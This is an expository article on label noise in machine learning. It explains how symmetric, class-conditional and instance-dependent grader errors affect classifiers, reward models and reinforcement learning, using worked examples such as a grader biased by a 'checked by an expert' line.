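# Random and Instance-Dependent Label Noise: Why Models Learn Cue-Driven Grading Errors

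## Graders, labels and irrelevant cues

Label noise is the difference between the labels used to train a machine-learning model and the true labels. A label is a judgment about an item, such as that an answer is right, that an X-ray shows pneumonia, or that one reply is better than another. People and programs produce labels in bulk, and some are wrong. Early theory dealt with random errors. Later work studied errors that depend on the item, for example on how blurred an X-ray is.

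Label noise matters for language models because much of their training now depends on judgments of their own answers. These judgments may come from a paid annotator, a program that compares the answer with a key, or a second language model. Researchers call the source a verifier, a grader or a judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the three terms interchangeably.

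Random mistakes by a grader largely average out over many examples. But a grader can also make mistakes in response to a cue, which is a feature of an item or its presentation that can change the verdict but has no bearing on the item's quality. One example is a claim that an expert checked the answer. Because mistakes that follow a cue form a pattern, a model can learn them.

### How verdicts become training data

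The simplest way to use a verdict is as a pass or fail label for a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes one. Its developers had a language model write 16 answers to each of nearly all the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the known solution. Training pushes the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, towards 1 on answers labelled correct and towards 0 on the rest. Many tasks have no known solution. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that developers of hallucination detectors, which flag statements a language model has made up, often take their labels from another language model.

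For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, annotators usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public data set of people's feedback on language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. PRISM records the second answer as preferred.

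From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for quality. It is often a language model in which they have replaced the final layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of preferring A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A language model can also replace the annotator, and the fitting works the same way.

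In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict affects the model more directly. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt and samples answers accordingly. The grader scores each sampled answer, the score is the reward, and training shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards. When the reward comes from a reward model, developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

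The reward can also be the verdict itself. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions in which an answer earns 1 if a judge model marks it correct and 0 otherwise. Plesner and colleagues study a graded version for medical, legal and financial questions, where a rubric lists what a good answer should contain and the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. For the medical questions, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights.

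A reward's effect on training can depend on the rewards given to other answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) take as the standard algorithm in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of grader errors, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. If one answer in a group of four passes, its reward is 0.75 above the group's average and the other three rewards are 0.25 below it. The algorithm then rescales these differences and trains on them.

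A classifier or reward model usually learns from data collected and labelled beforehand. But a policy generates the answers that the grader labels, so the mix of answers changes as the policy changes.

### True labels, observed labels and flip rates

One notation covers all of these uses. Let x stand for an item with all its features, including any cue. For a classifier or a policy with pass-or-fail rewards, x is a prompt and one answer. The true label y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The observed label ỹ (read "y tilde") is 1 if the grader passes the answer and 0 if it fails it. For preferences, x is a prompt and two answers, A and B; y is 1 if A is actually better, and ỹ is 1 if the grader picks A.

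The true label presupposes a standard that nobody can apply perfectly. Plesner and colleagues use the term "oracle verifier" for a grader that always returns the correct verdict. Such a grader is unattainable, and people and language models only approximate it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the standard also involves a choice. Passing an answer that reaches the correct result through faulty steps is right if the designer wants correct results, but an error if the designer wants valid reasoning. An error rate therefore means little unless the standard is stated.

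A grader can err in two directions. A false pass is a wrong answer graded as right, and a false fail is a right answer graded as wrong; much of the literature says false positive and false negative. The flip rates give the probability of each error for an item with features x:

α(x) = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, x), the false-pass rate

β(x) = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1, x), the false-fail rate

The clean posterior p(x) = P(y = 1 | x) is the probability that an item with features x is truly right. The noisy posterior q(x) = P(ỹ = 1 | x) is the probability that such an item is labeled "right". A model trained only on observed labels gets direct evidence about q but not about p.

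The clean posterior can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even if the grader never errs, because the features may not settle the matter. If x records only the topic and length of an answer, perhaps 70% of the answers with a given topic and length are right. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, keep the word "noise" for the additional uncertainty that the labelling process brings in. They also derive the formula that joins the two posteriors:

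q(x) = (1 − β(x)) · p(x) + α(x) · (1 − p(x))

An item passes if it is right and is not falsely failed (the first term), or if it is wrong and is falsely passed (the second term). With p = 0.70, a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 5%, the noisy posterior is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.725.

Collecting the terms in p gives q(x) = α(x) + (1 − α(x) − β(x)) · p(x). If the two flip rates add to 1, the clean posterior p(x) drops out, and the observed label carries no information about the true one. Menon and colleagues therefore assume that α(x) + β(x) is below 1 for every item. For tasks with more than two labels, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, arrange the flip rates in a matrix with one row for each true label and one column for each observed label. With two labels, α(x) and β(x) determine the whole matrix.

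### Symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Plesner and colleagues describe two hypothetical students, one with a teaching assistant who grades 30% of the homework incorrectly and one whose assistant gets 10% wrong. These percentages don't determine which answers the assistants misgrade. Models of label noise make different assumptions about this, so they differ in what α and β in the notation above may depend on.

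Under **symmetric noise**, errors strike every item and every class with the same probability ε:

α(x) = β(x) = ε for every x

A teaching assistant who judges each answer correctly but mistypes one mark in twenty produces symmetric noise with ε = 0.05. The model goes back to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from inspections that misidentify each traveller independently, with a fixed probability below one half. At one half, the inspections would give no information about who is a smuggler. With K classes, symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly, so each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability ε/(K − 1) (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*).

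Under **class-conditional noise**, the probability of an error depends on the true label and on nothing else about the item:

α(x) = α and β(x) = β for every x

An assistant who gives students the benefit of the doubt might pass 15% of wrong answers and fail only 2% of right ones. The noise is class-conditional if every wrong answer has the same 15% chance of passing, whatever its length, topic or handwriting. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) describe an example from image labelling where annotators mistake wolves for huskies at a roughly constant rate, regardless of the picture's background or angle.

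**Instance-dependent noise**, also called feature-dependent noise, removes that restriction. The probability of an error depends on the features of the item:

α(x) or β(x) takes different values for different x

An assistant who misreads only untidy pages produces instance-dependent label noise, as does a radiologist who mislabels blurry X-rays more often than sharp ones. Preference labels are noisy in the same way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a recorded preference is reversed as a function of the content of the two answers and the relation between them.

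In most of these cases, the feature makes the item harder to judge. A cue-driven error is a wrong verdict whose probability depends on whether a cue is present, and it can occur even when the item is easy to judge. Both kinds of error are instance-dependent noise, since the definition requires only that flip rates vary with x.

Terms for label noise vary between fields. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses the statistical terms "completely at random" for symmetric noise, "at random" for class-conditional noise and "not at random" for instance-dependent noise. Gupta and Joshi call an error "random" if it is independent of the question and the answer once the true label is fixed, which includes both symmetric and class-conditional noise. They call errors that depend on a property of the answer "systematic". Menon and colleagues use "instance-dependent" only for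 noise with α(x) = β(x) at every item, and call the general case "instance- and label-dependent" noise.

Sets of labels with the same error rate can contain quite different errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes several noisy versions of the labels for a hallucination detection data set, each with 15% noise. One flips labels at random. Another uses one annotator's labels wherever they differ from the final ones, to imitate a gap in that annotator's training. A third draws dissenting labels at random from all annotators, to imitate loose quality control.

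### The grading example

Suppose that half of all answers are right and that a fifth of answers include the line "checked by an expert". Anyone can type the line, and right and wrong answers include it equally often, so it is not evidence of whether an answer is right. The grader misgrades 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers that lack the line. Among answers with the line, it passes 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones.

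These figures are invented, but researchers do study cues of this type. One example of authority bias in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) is a note saying that a group of Oxford researchers verified an answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain that a change of verdict counts as an error in such tests because the worse of two answers is still worse after a fake citation is added to it, so an unbiased judge keeps its verdict. Real graders do not all respond to cues the way the example assumes. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's, whereas the specialised judging models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked answers down for invented citations.

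Of 1,000 answers, 500 are right and 500 are wrong, and 100 of each contain the line. The grader's verdicts are as follows.

| Answer | Number | Passed | Failed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, without the line | 400 | 380 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Right, with the line | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| Wrong, without the line | 400 | 20 | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| Wrong, with the line | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
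| All answers | 1,000 | 588 | 412 | 132 | 13.2% |

The overall error rate is (20 + 2 + 20 + 90) / 1,000 = 13.2%. The false-pass rate counts only the 500 wrong answers, of which the grader passes 20 + 90 = 110, or 22%. The false-fail rate counts only the 500 right answers, of which the grader fails 20 + 2 = 22, or 4.4%. Weighting the flip rates by how common the line is gives the same results:

false-pass rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22

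false-fail rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.044

Without the line, α(x) and β(x) are both 0.05. With it, α(x) is 0.90 and β(x) is 0.02. The noise is instance-dependent in the general sense, because the flip rates vary with a feature of the item and also differ between right and wrong answers. The two rates with the line add up to 0.92, which is less than 1, so a verdict on an answer with the line still gives a little information about whether the answer is right.

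The line makes the grader more likely to pass any answer that contains it. This reduces false fails on right answers from 5% to 2%, but it also makes the grader pass more wrong answers. Wrong answers with the line make up a tenth of all answers but account for 90 of the 132 errors, or 68%. Lukassen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in judges that compare two answers, where a cue that biases the judge toward an answer does harm only if that answer is the worse one.

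Someone who checked the verdicts against the true labels without recording which answers contained the line would see only that the grader passed 22% of wrong answers and failed 4.4% of right ones. A class-conditional grader, which ignores the line and makes these errors at random with the same probabilities, would produce the same averages. A symmetric grader with ε = 0.132 would match the overall average of 132 errors per 1,000 answers, but not the split between false passes and false fails. Of the 100 wrong answers that contain the line, the symmetric grader passes about 13 on average, the class-conditional grader 22, and the grader in the example 90.

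## Why random flips average out

Random flips weaken the evidence in a set of labels but don't reverse it. If a grader reverses 13.2% of its verdicts at random, most right answers still pass and most wrong ones still fail, so a model that learns the usual verdict for each kind of answer learns the correct one. This reasoning assumes that the flip rate doesn't depend on an item's features, though it may vary with the true label.

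### The pull towards one half

Under symmetric noise both flip rates equal ε, and the formula that joins the clean and noisy posteriors shortens to

q(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · p(x)

This identity is the starting point for van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) · (p(x) − 1/2)

Random flips multiply the clean posterior's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so the noisy posterior is closer to one half but stays on the same side. With ε = 0.132, the multiplier is 0.736. An answer that is 90% likely to be right then passes with probability 0.794, and one that is 30% likely to be right passes with probability 0.353.

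The classifier with the fewest expected errors predicts "right" wherever the probability of "right" exceeds one half. Since p and q are on the same side of one half for every item, the best classifier for the noisy labels makes the same predictions as the best one for the true labels. If ε is above one half, the multiplier is negative, and the two classifiers make opposite predictions.

Using a single flip rate ε for every item makes the noise independent of the features x. If the rate varied with x, the noise would shift the average label more for some items than for others, and might shift it by different amounts for right and wrong answers.

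### Random flips in the grading example

Suppose the model sees enough of each answer to tell whether it is right, so p is either 1 or 0. A symmetric grader with ε = 0.132 then produces these verdicts on average.

| Answer | Number | Passed | Failed | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, without the line | 400 | 347.2 | 52.8 | Pass |
| Right, with the line | 100 | 86.8 | 13.2 | Pass |
| Wrong, without the line | 400 | 52.8 | 347.2 | Fail |
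| Wrong, with the line | 100 | 13.2 | 86.8 | Fail |

A model that predicts the usual verdict for each group classifies all 1,000 answers correctly. It disagrees with about 132 of its training labels, all of them wrong. The line "checked by an expert" has no effect on the learned rule because, with or without the line, right answers pass 86.8% of the time and wrong answers pass 13.2%.

Actual counts vary only a little around these averages. Among the 100 wrong answers with the line, the number of false passes has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so a majority of false passes would be about 11 standard deviations above the average. A wrong majority is more likely in smaller groups, occurring about 1.9% of the time with five labels and about four times in a million with 25. These figures assume that the flips are independent of one another and of the features.

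Noise raises the number of labels a model needs. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a signal that is 0.736 times as strong takes roughly 1/0.736², or 1.8, times as many labels to detect. At ε = 0.4, it takes 25 times as many.

### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Training usually minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a label, rather than counting verdicts group by group. The risk is the average loss over the whole population of items, and its minimiser is the model with the lowest risk.

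For a model that can represent any function, the choice of loss hardly matters. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, under symmetric noise, such a model trained with any "classification-calibrated" loss is as accurate as one trained on clean labels. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it over all functions also minimises the number of errors. A simpler model cannot fit every item, so better predictions on some items mean worse predictions on others. Noise can change which trade-off has the lowest risk.

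Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a condition that prevents this for two classes, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to any number. They call a loss L symmetric if its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model f outputs:

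L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C

The proof takes a few lines. A label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and becomes each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability ε/(K − 1). By the condition, the losses on the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the true label. If R(f) is the risk on true labels, the risk on noisy labels is therefore

R̃(f) = (1 − ε) · R(f) + ε/(K − 1) · (C − R(f))

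= εC/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) · R(f)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is the clean risk times a constant. That constant is positive if ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The noisy risk then ranks all models exactly as the clean risk does, so the two have the same minimiser. This step again requires the flips to be independent of the features, because ε can come outside the average over items only if it is the same for all of them.

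Mean absolute error satisfies the condition, but cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, does not. If u is the probability that the model gives to the observed label, cross-entropy is −ln u and mean absolute error is 2 − 2u. Summed over all K labels, mean absolute error is always 2K − 2. With two classes, the cross-entropy sum is 1.39 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, but 4.62 if it gives one of them 0.99. Random flips therefore penalize a confident model more than a less confident one under cross-entropy, but penalize both equally under mean absolute error.

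The two losses also lead to different outputs. With unlimited data and a flexible model, minimising cross-entropy gives the noisy posterior, so a right answer in the example gets 0.868, where clean labels would give 1. Expected mean absolute error is linear in the model's output, so its minimum is at 1 if q is above one half and at 0 if q is below. Minimising it recovers the correct decisions but gives no usable probabilities.

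Ghosh and colleagues compared the losses on six data sets by flipping training labels at random and measuring accuracy on clean test labels. Four of the data sets show the range of results.

| Data set | Flips added | Cross-entropy: clean, then noisy | Mean absolute error: clean, then noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60% | 99.4%, 58.9% | 99.2%, 98.0% |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 60% | 91.3%, 79.1% | 87.3%, 86.4% |
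| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60% | 78.1%, 30.8% | 78.1%, 53.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews, two classes) | 30% | 88.1%, 64.7% | 88.1%, 73.5% |

Mean absolute error lost less accuracy on all four datasets, but it still lost a lot on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and on RCV1 it was four points worse even without added noise. It also trains slowly. With two classes, a label to which the model gives probability u pushes the model's raw score by 1 − u under cross-entropy and by 2u(1 − u) under mean absolute error. When u is 0.01, the push is 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.02 under mean absolute error. Labels with very low probability therefore have almost no effect on training under mean absolute error. Some of these are random flips, but others are correct labels on items that the model has yet to learn.

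### Class-conditional noise moves the cut-off

Now let the flip rates differ between right and wrong answers, and take the averages from the grading example: a false-pass rate α of 0.22 and a false-fail rate β of 0.044, with errors that are random within each class. The noisy posterior is

q(x) = 0.22 + 0.736 · p(x)

An answer with an even chance of being right now passes 58.8% of the time. The correct cut-off on the noisy posterior is therefore 0.588 instead of 0.5, or in general (1 + α − β)/2. A model that keeps the old cut-off accepts every answer with more than a 38% chance of being right. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this shift in *Learning with Noisy Labels* and show that the best classifiers for the noisy and true labels differ only in their cut-off. The result requires that the flip rates not depend on the features, because one cut-off can work for all items only if α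 and β are the same for all of them.

The shift does no harm if every item is clear-cut. With p equal to 0 or 1, the noisy posterior is either 0.22 or 0.956, and both cut-offs separate the two. The conditions under which Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to class-conditional noise describe a case of this kind. The loss must be symmetric, and three further things must hold:

- The best available model has a clean risk of zero, so it fits the true labels perfectly.
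- The loss on any single label lies between 0 and C/(K − 1). Mean absolute error meets this condition.
- An item of any class keeps its correct label with a higher probability than it receives any particular wrong one. With two classes, this means that α and β are both below one half.

The first condition is restrictive, as the paper acknowledges. In its experiments, training with mean absolute error still did well under class-conditional noise, reaching 97.1% accuracy on MNIST compared with 57.8% for cross-entropy.

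If the clean risk is not zero, the designer can restore the cut-off by weighting the labels. For a symmetric loss, Ghosh and colleagues multiply the loss on every "fail" label by (1 + α − β)/(1 − α + β), which is 1.43 in the example, and prove that the minimiser is then the same as on clean data. Natarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for weighted versions of common convex losses. They choose the single weight by testing several values on held-out data.

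### Backward and forward correction

If the designer knows both flip rates, the noisy posterior can be converted back into the clean one. Solving the formula for p gives

p(x) = (q(x) − α) / (1 − α − β)

The corrected probability that an answer is right is the noisy posterior minus the false-pass rate, divided by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 55.1% of the answers of some kind pass, the corrected probability is (0.551 − 0.22)/0.736, or 45%. Correction therefore changes the model's decision on these answers from accept to reject. Loss correction builds the same arithmetic into training in one of two ways.

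Backward correction changes the loss. Let L(1) and L(0) be the ordinary losses of some output if the label is "right" or "wrong". Natarajan and colleagues look for replacements, here B(1) and B(0), that equal the ordinary losses once averaged over the grader's errors:

(1 − β) · B(1) + β · B(0) = L(1) for a right answer

α · B(1) + (1 − α) · B(0) = L(0) for a wrong answer

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

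B(1) = [(1 − α) · L(1) − β · L(0)] / (1 − α − β)

B(0) = [(1 − β) · L(0) − α · L(1)] / (1 − α − β)

If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, its cross-entropy is 0.223 for the label "right" and 1.609 for "wrong". The corrected losses are 0.140 for a pass and 2.024 for a fail. The grader passes a right answer 95.6% of the time and fails it 4.4% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.956 × 0.140 + 0.044 × 2.024 = 0.223, the same as with a perfect grader. The method gives a fail more weight because this grader rarely fails a right answer. A corrected loss can be negative. For example, if the model's output is 0.95, the corrected loss for a pass, B(1), is −0.125.

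Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the method to many classes by multiplying the vector of losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip rates. They also analyse forward correction, which leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. The model outputs an estimate p̂ of the clean posterior, and the training code converts it into the pass rate that the grader would produce:

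q̂(x) = α + (1 − α − β) · p̂(x)

An output of 0.8 becomes 0.809. Training then compares q̂ with the observed labels. With cross-entropy, the fit is best when q̂ equals the noisy posterior, which happens exactly when p̂ equals the clean posterior.

Backward correction has the stronger guarantee. It gives every model the same expected loss as clean labels would, so it also works for models too simple to fit the truth. Forward correction guarantees only that the minimiser is the same, and only if the model is flexible enough to reach it. Both methods need label flips to be independent of the features, because they apply one matrix of flip rates to every item.

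Both methods also require that matrix. A designer can estimate it by checking a sample of labels by hand. Patrini and colleagues describe how to estimate it from the noisy labels alone. An answer that is certainly right passes with probability 1 − β, and one that is certainly wrong passes with probability α, so a trained network's highest and lowest predicted pass rates give both flip rates. This works only if such clear-cut answers exist and the network predicts the noisy labels accurately. It also relies again on the flip rates being independent of the features, because it applies the rates from a few extreme items to all the others.

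The quality of the estimate matters a great deal. In the experiments below, Patrini and colleagues gave 60% of the images in certain classes the label of a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat. Because most labels in those classes were then wrong, a model trained without correction learned the wrong class, but knowing the matrix still made it possible to correct for the wrong labels.

| Data set | No noise | Noise, no correction | Backward: rates known, estimated | Forward: rates known, estimated |
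|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0%, 67.4% | 97.3%, 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3%, 66.7% | 87.6%, 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8%, 18.5% | 68.4%, 15.9% |

Forward correction removed almost all the damage when the flip rates were known. It helped much less with estimated rates, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than no correction. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, using flip rates the researchers calculated from 50,000 images with both clean and noisy labels. They describe class-conditional noise as an approximation of real labelling errors.

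### Convex losses and linear models

Symmetric noise can ruin a simple model even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio prove this for convex potentials in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010). Convex potentials are convex losses that never rise as the score moves towards the correct label and approach zero as the model becomes confidently right. According to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), they include the losses behind AdaBoost and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many weak classifiers into a strong one. The theorem also covers logistic regression, which is a linear model trained with cross-entropy.

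The proof uses four examples with two features each, all with the true label "positive". One lies at (1, 0), two lie at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The model computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. A model that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. But it gives (1, 0) a much higher score than the others, so a convex loss is large whenever that example's label flips. Shifting weight to the second feature reduces this loss, and also reduces the loss on (γ, 5γ). As a result, the model with the lowest noisy risk misclassifies both examples at (γ, −γ), giving it a 50% error rate, which is no better than guessing.

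For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, some value of γ produces this failure. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents it.

Long and Servedio explain that a linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones. Van Rooyen and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted models implies that the result does not hold for models that aren't restricted to being linear. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, likewise trace the failure to linear separators rather than to the losses or algorithms. Later authors have often overlooked this. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects statements of Long and Servedio's theorem from other papers, and several say that convex losses in general fail under random noise, without mentioning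 linear models.

A different convex loss can also solve the problem. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the "unhinged" loss, 1 − yv, where v is the model's score and y is +1 or −1. Its values for the two labels always sum to 2, so it is symmetric. It is not a convex potential, because it keeps falling below zero as the score improves, and these negative values offset the losses from confident mistakes on flipped labels. It is the only symmetric convex loss, up to scaling and shifting. However, Patrini and colleagues had to add a normalising layer to make it work in deep networks, and on CIFAR-100 without added noise it reached 50.9% accuracy, against 68.5% for cross-entropy.

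### No loss handles every class-conditional rate

Symmetric losses work without knowledge of ε, but *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that no loss works without knowledge of α and β, except trivial losses that do not depend on the model's output. Symmetric noise is a special case of class-conditional noise, so a loss that is robust to every pair of rates would have to be symmetric. But the unhinged loss and the plain count of errors are both symmetric, and neither is robust when α and β differ.

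The moving cut-off shows why. Suppose that half the answers of some kind pass. If α is 0.22 and β is 0.044, such an answer has a 38% chance of being right, and the model should reject it. If the two rates are swapped, the chance is 62%, and the model should accept it. The labels for these answers look the same in both cases, so a loss without information about the rates cannot give the correct decision in both. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for class-conditional noise, which covers only problems where a model can fit the true labels perfectly.

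One way around the result is to give up the usual measure of accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove in the same paper that a symmetric loss can minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, even when α and β are unknown. *L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) replaces the sum of losses over single examples with a loss based on the table of how often each prediction occurs together with each label. Class-conditional noise changes this loss only by a constant, but the loss is the same for a perfect classifier and one with the class names swapped. The paper also formally assumes that the noise is independent of the features.

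### Large networks can memorise random flips

All the guarantees about minimisers concern the risk, which is an average over the whole population of items and all possible flips. But a training set is finite, and often contains only one verdict on each answer. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that deep networks easily memorise completely random labels.

In the grading example, a network that memorises all 1,000 verdicts fits its training data perfectly, including about 132 errors, while the correct rule fits only about 868 of the labels. Every loss that rewards agreement with the training labels, including symmetric losses, is therefore lower for the network that memorises. Its mean absolute error on the training set is 0, compared with 2 × 0.132 = 0.264 for a fully confident model that is always correct. If mean absolute error resists memorisation in practice,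 this is at least partly because labels the model gives low probability have so little effect on training.

Ghosh and colleagues (2017) prove a guarantee for training on finite data. With a symmetric loss and symmetric noise, the trained classifier's error rate approaches that of the clean minimiser as the data grow, provided the model family has a finite "VC dimension", a measure of how many arbitrary labellings it can fit. This guarantee is of little use for a network that can memorise its whole training set. Patrini and colleagues note that, in theory, loss correction is unnecessary under symmetric noise for a very flexible model with unlimited data, but it can help when data are limited.

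Random flips have no feature in common, so a network has to memorise them one at a time and learns no general rule from them to apply to new answers. A memorised flip can still spoil predictions on similar answers, but making memorisation harder reduces the damage. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy became less sensitive to label noise with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

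## What a model converges to when errors depend on the item

Given enough labels, a flexible classifier converges to the most common verdict for each kind of item, predicting "right" where the noisy posterior q(x) is above one half and "wrong" where it is below. Random flips leave these verdicts correct. If the flip rate depends on the item, the verdicts may still be correct, or the model may stay wrong about certain items however many labels it is trained on. The outcome depends less on the overall error rate than on whether the errors favour one verdict and how often they recur on the same kind of item.

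### Item-dependent errors that do no harm

Suppose the flip rate varies between items but is the same for right and wrong answers, so that α(x) = β(x) = ε(x), and that it is below one half for every item. A teaching assistant with poor eyesight might misgrade 40% of untidy pages and 5% of tidy ones, whether or not the answers are right. Menon and colleagues analyse this case, and the journal version of their paper, *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, calls such noise "label-independent". Putting ε(x) into the formula for the noisy posterior gives

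q(x) = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x)) · p(x)

q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2)

This is the identity for symmetric noise, except that the multiplier now differs between items. Every multiplier is still positive, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is still the best for the true ones. An answer that is 90% likely to be right passes with probability 0.86 on a tidy page and 0.58 on an untidy one, so a pass is the more likely result in both cases.

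Menon and colleagues also bound the error of models that have not yet reached the best classifier. A model's excess error is the gap between its error rate and the lowest possible one. The excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the excess error on noisy labels, where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any item. For the assistant this factor is 5, so a model within one percentage point of the best on noisy labels is within five points of the best on true labels. As more labels bring the excess error on noisy labels to zero, the excess error on true labels also goes to zero.

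The guarantee covers only verdicts, so a model can still rank answers in the wrong order. On a tidy page, an answer with a 60% chance of being right passes 59% of the time, slightly more often than the untidy answer with a 90% chance. A model that ranks answers by pass rate therefore places the tidy answer first, even though it is less likely to be right. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if the flip rate is highest for items with an even chance of being right and falls as that chance approaches 0% or 100%.

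Cut-offs other than one half also have to differ between tidy and untidy pages. To accept only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, a designer would have to require a pass rate of 77% on tidy pages but only 56% on untidy ones. The designer would need to know the flip rates to calculate these cut-offs.

The proof also assumes that the model can choose its verdict on each kind of item separately. This assumption is unnecessary with random noise, which preserves the expected ordering of all candidate models, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Item-dependent noise can change the ordering. A model that is wrong about ten untidy pages adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 disagreements with the labels on average, while a model that is wrong about five tidy pages adds 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The first model therefore agrees with the labels more often on average,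 although it makes twice as many mistakes.

A theorem by Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, which Menon and colleagues restate, limits this damage. If the best model in a family has an error rate of 4% on true labels, the one that fits the assistant's labels best has an error rate of at most 5 × 4% = 20%. If the family contains a perfect model, the one that fits the assistant's labels best also makes no errors on true labels.

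Menon and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They removed ambiguous digits so that a linear rule could separate the rest perfectly, then flipped training labels more often for digits close to the dividing line. They used the Isotron, an algorithm that fits a linear score together with a rising curve from scores to label probabilities. Its accuracy on clean test labels fell from 95.7% with 30% of training labels flipped to 80.9% with 45% flipped. Theory predicts such a decline for a fixed number of labels, because the multiplier 1 − 2ε(x) approaches zero as the flip rate approaches one half.

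### A shifted threshold

Now let the two flip rates differ. The best classifier for the noisy labels passes an item if

α(x) + (1 − α(x) − β(x)) · p(x) > 1/2

Since α(x) + β(x) is below 1, dividing by the bracket preserves the inequality:

p(x) > (1/2 − α(x)) / (1 − α(x) − β(x))

The right-hand side is the threshold that the noisy labels set on the clean posterior. It should be 0.50, but with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 5%, it falls to 0.20/0.65 = 0.31, so the model accepts any answer with more than a 31% chance of being right.

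| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Threshold | Answers the model misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | None |
| 40% | 40% | 0.50 | None |
| 30% | 5% | 0.31 | Accepts those with a 31–50% chance of being right |
| 45% | 5% | 0.10 | Accepts those with a 10–50% chance |
| 5% | 30% | 0.69 | Rejects those with a 50–69% chance |
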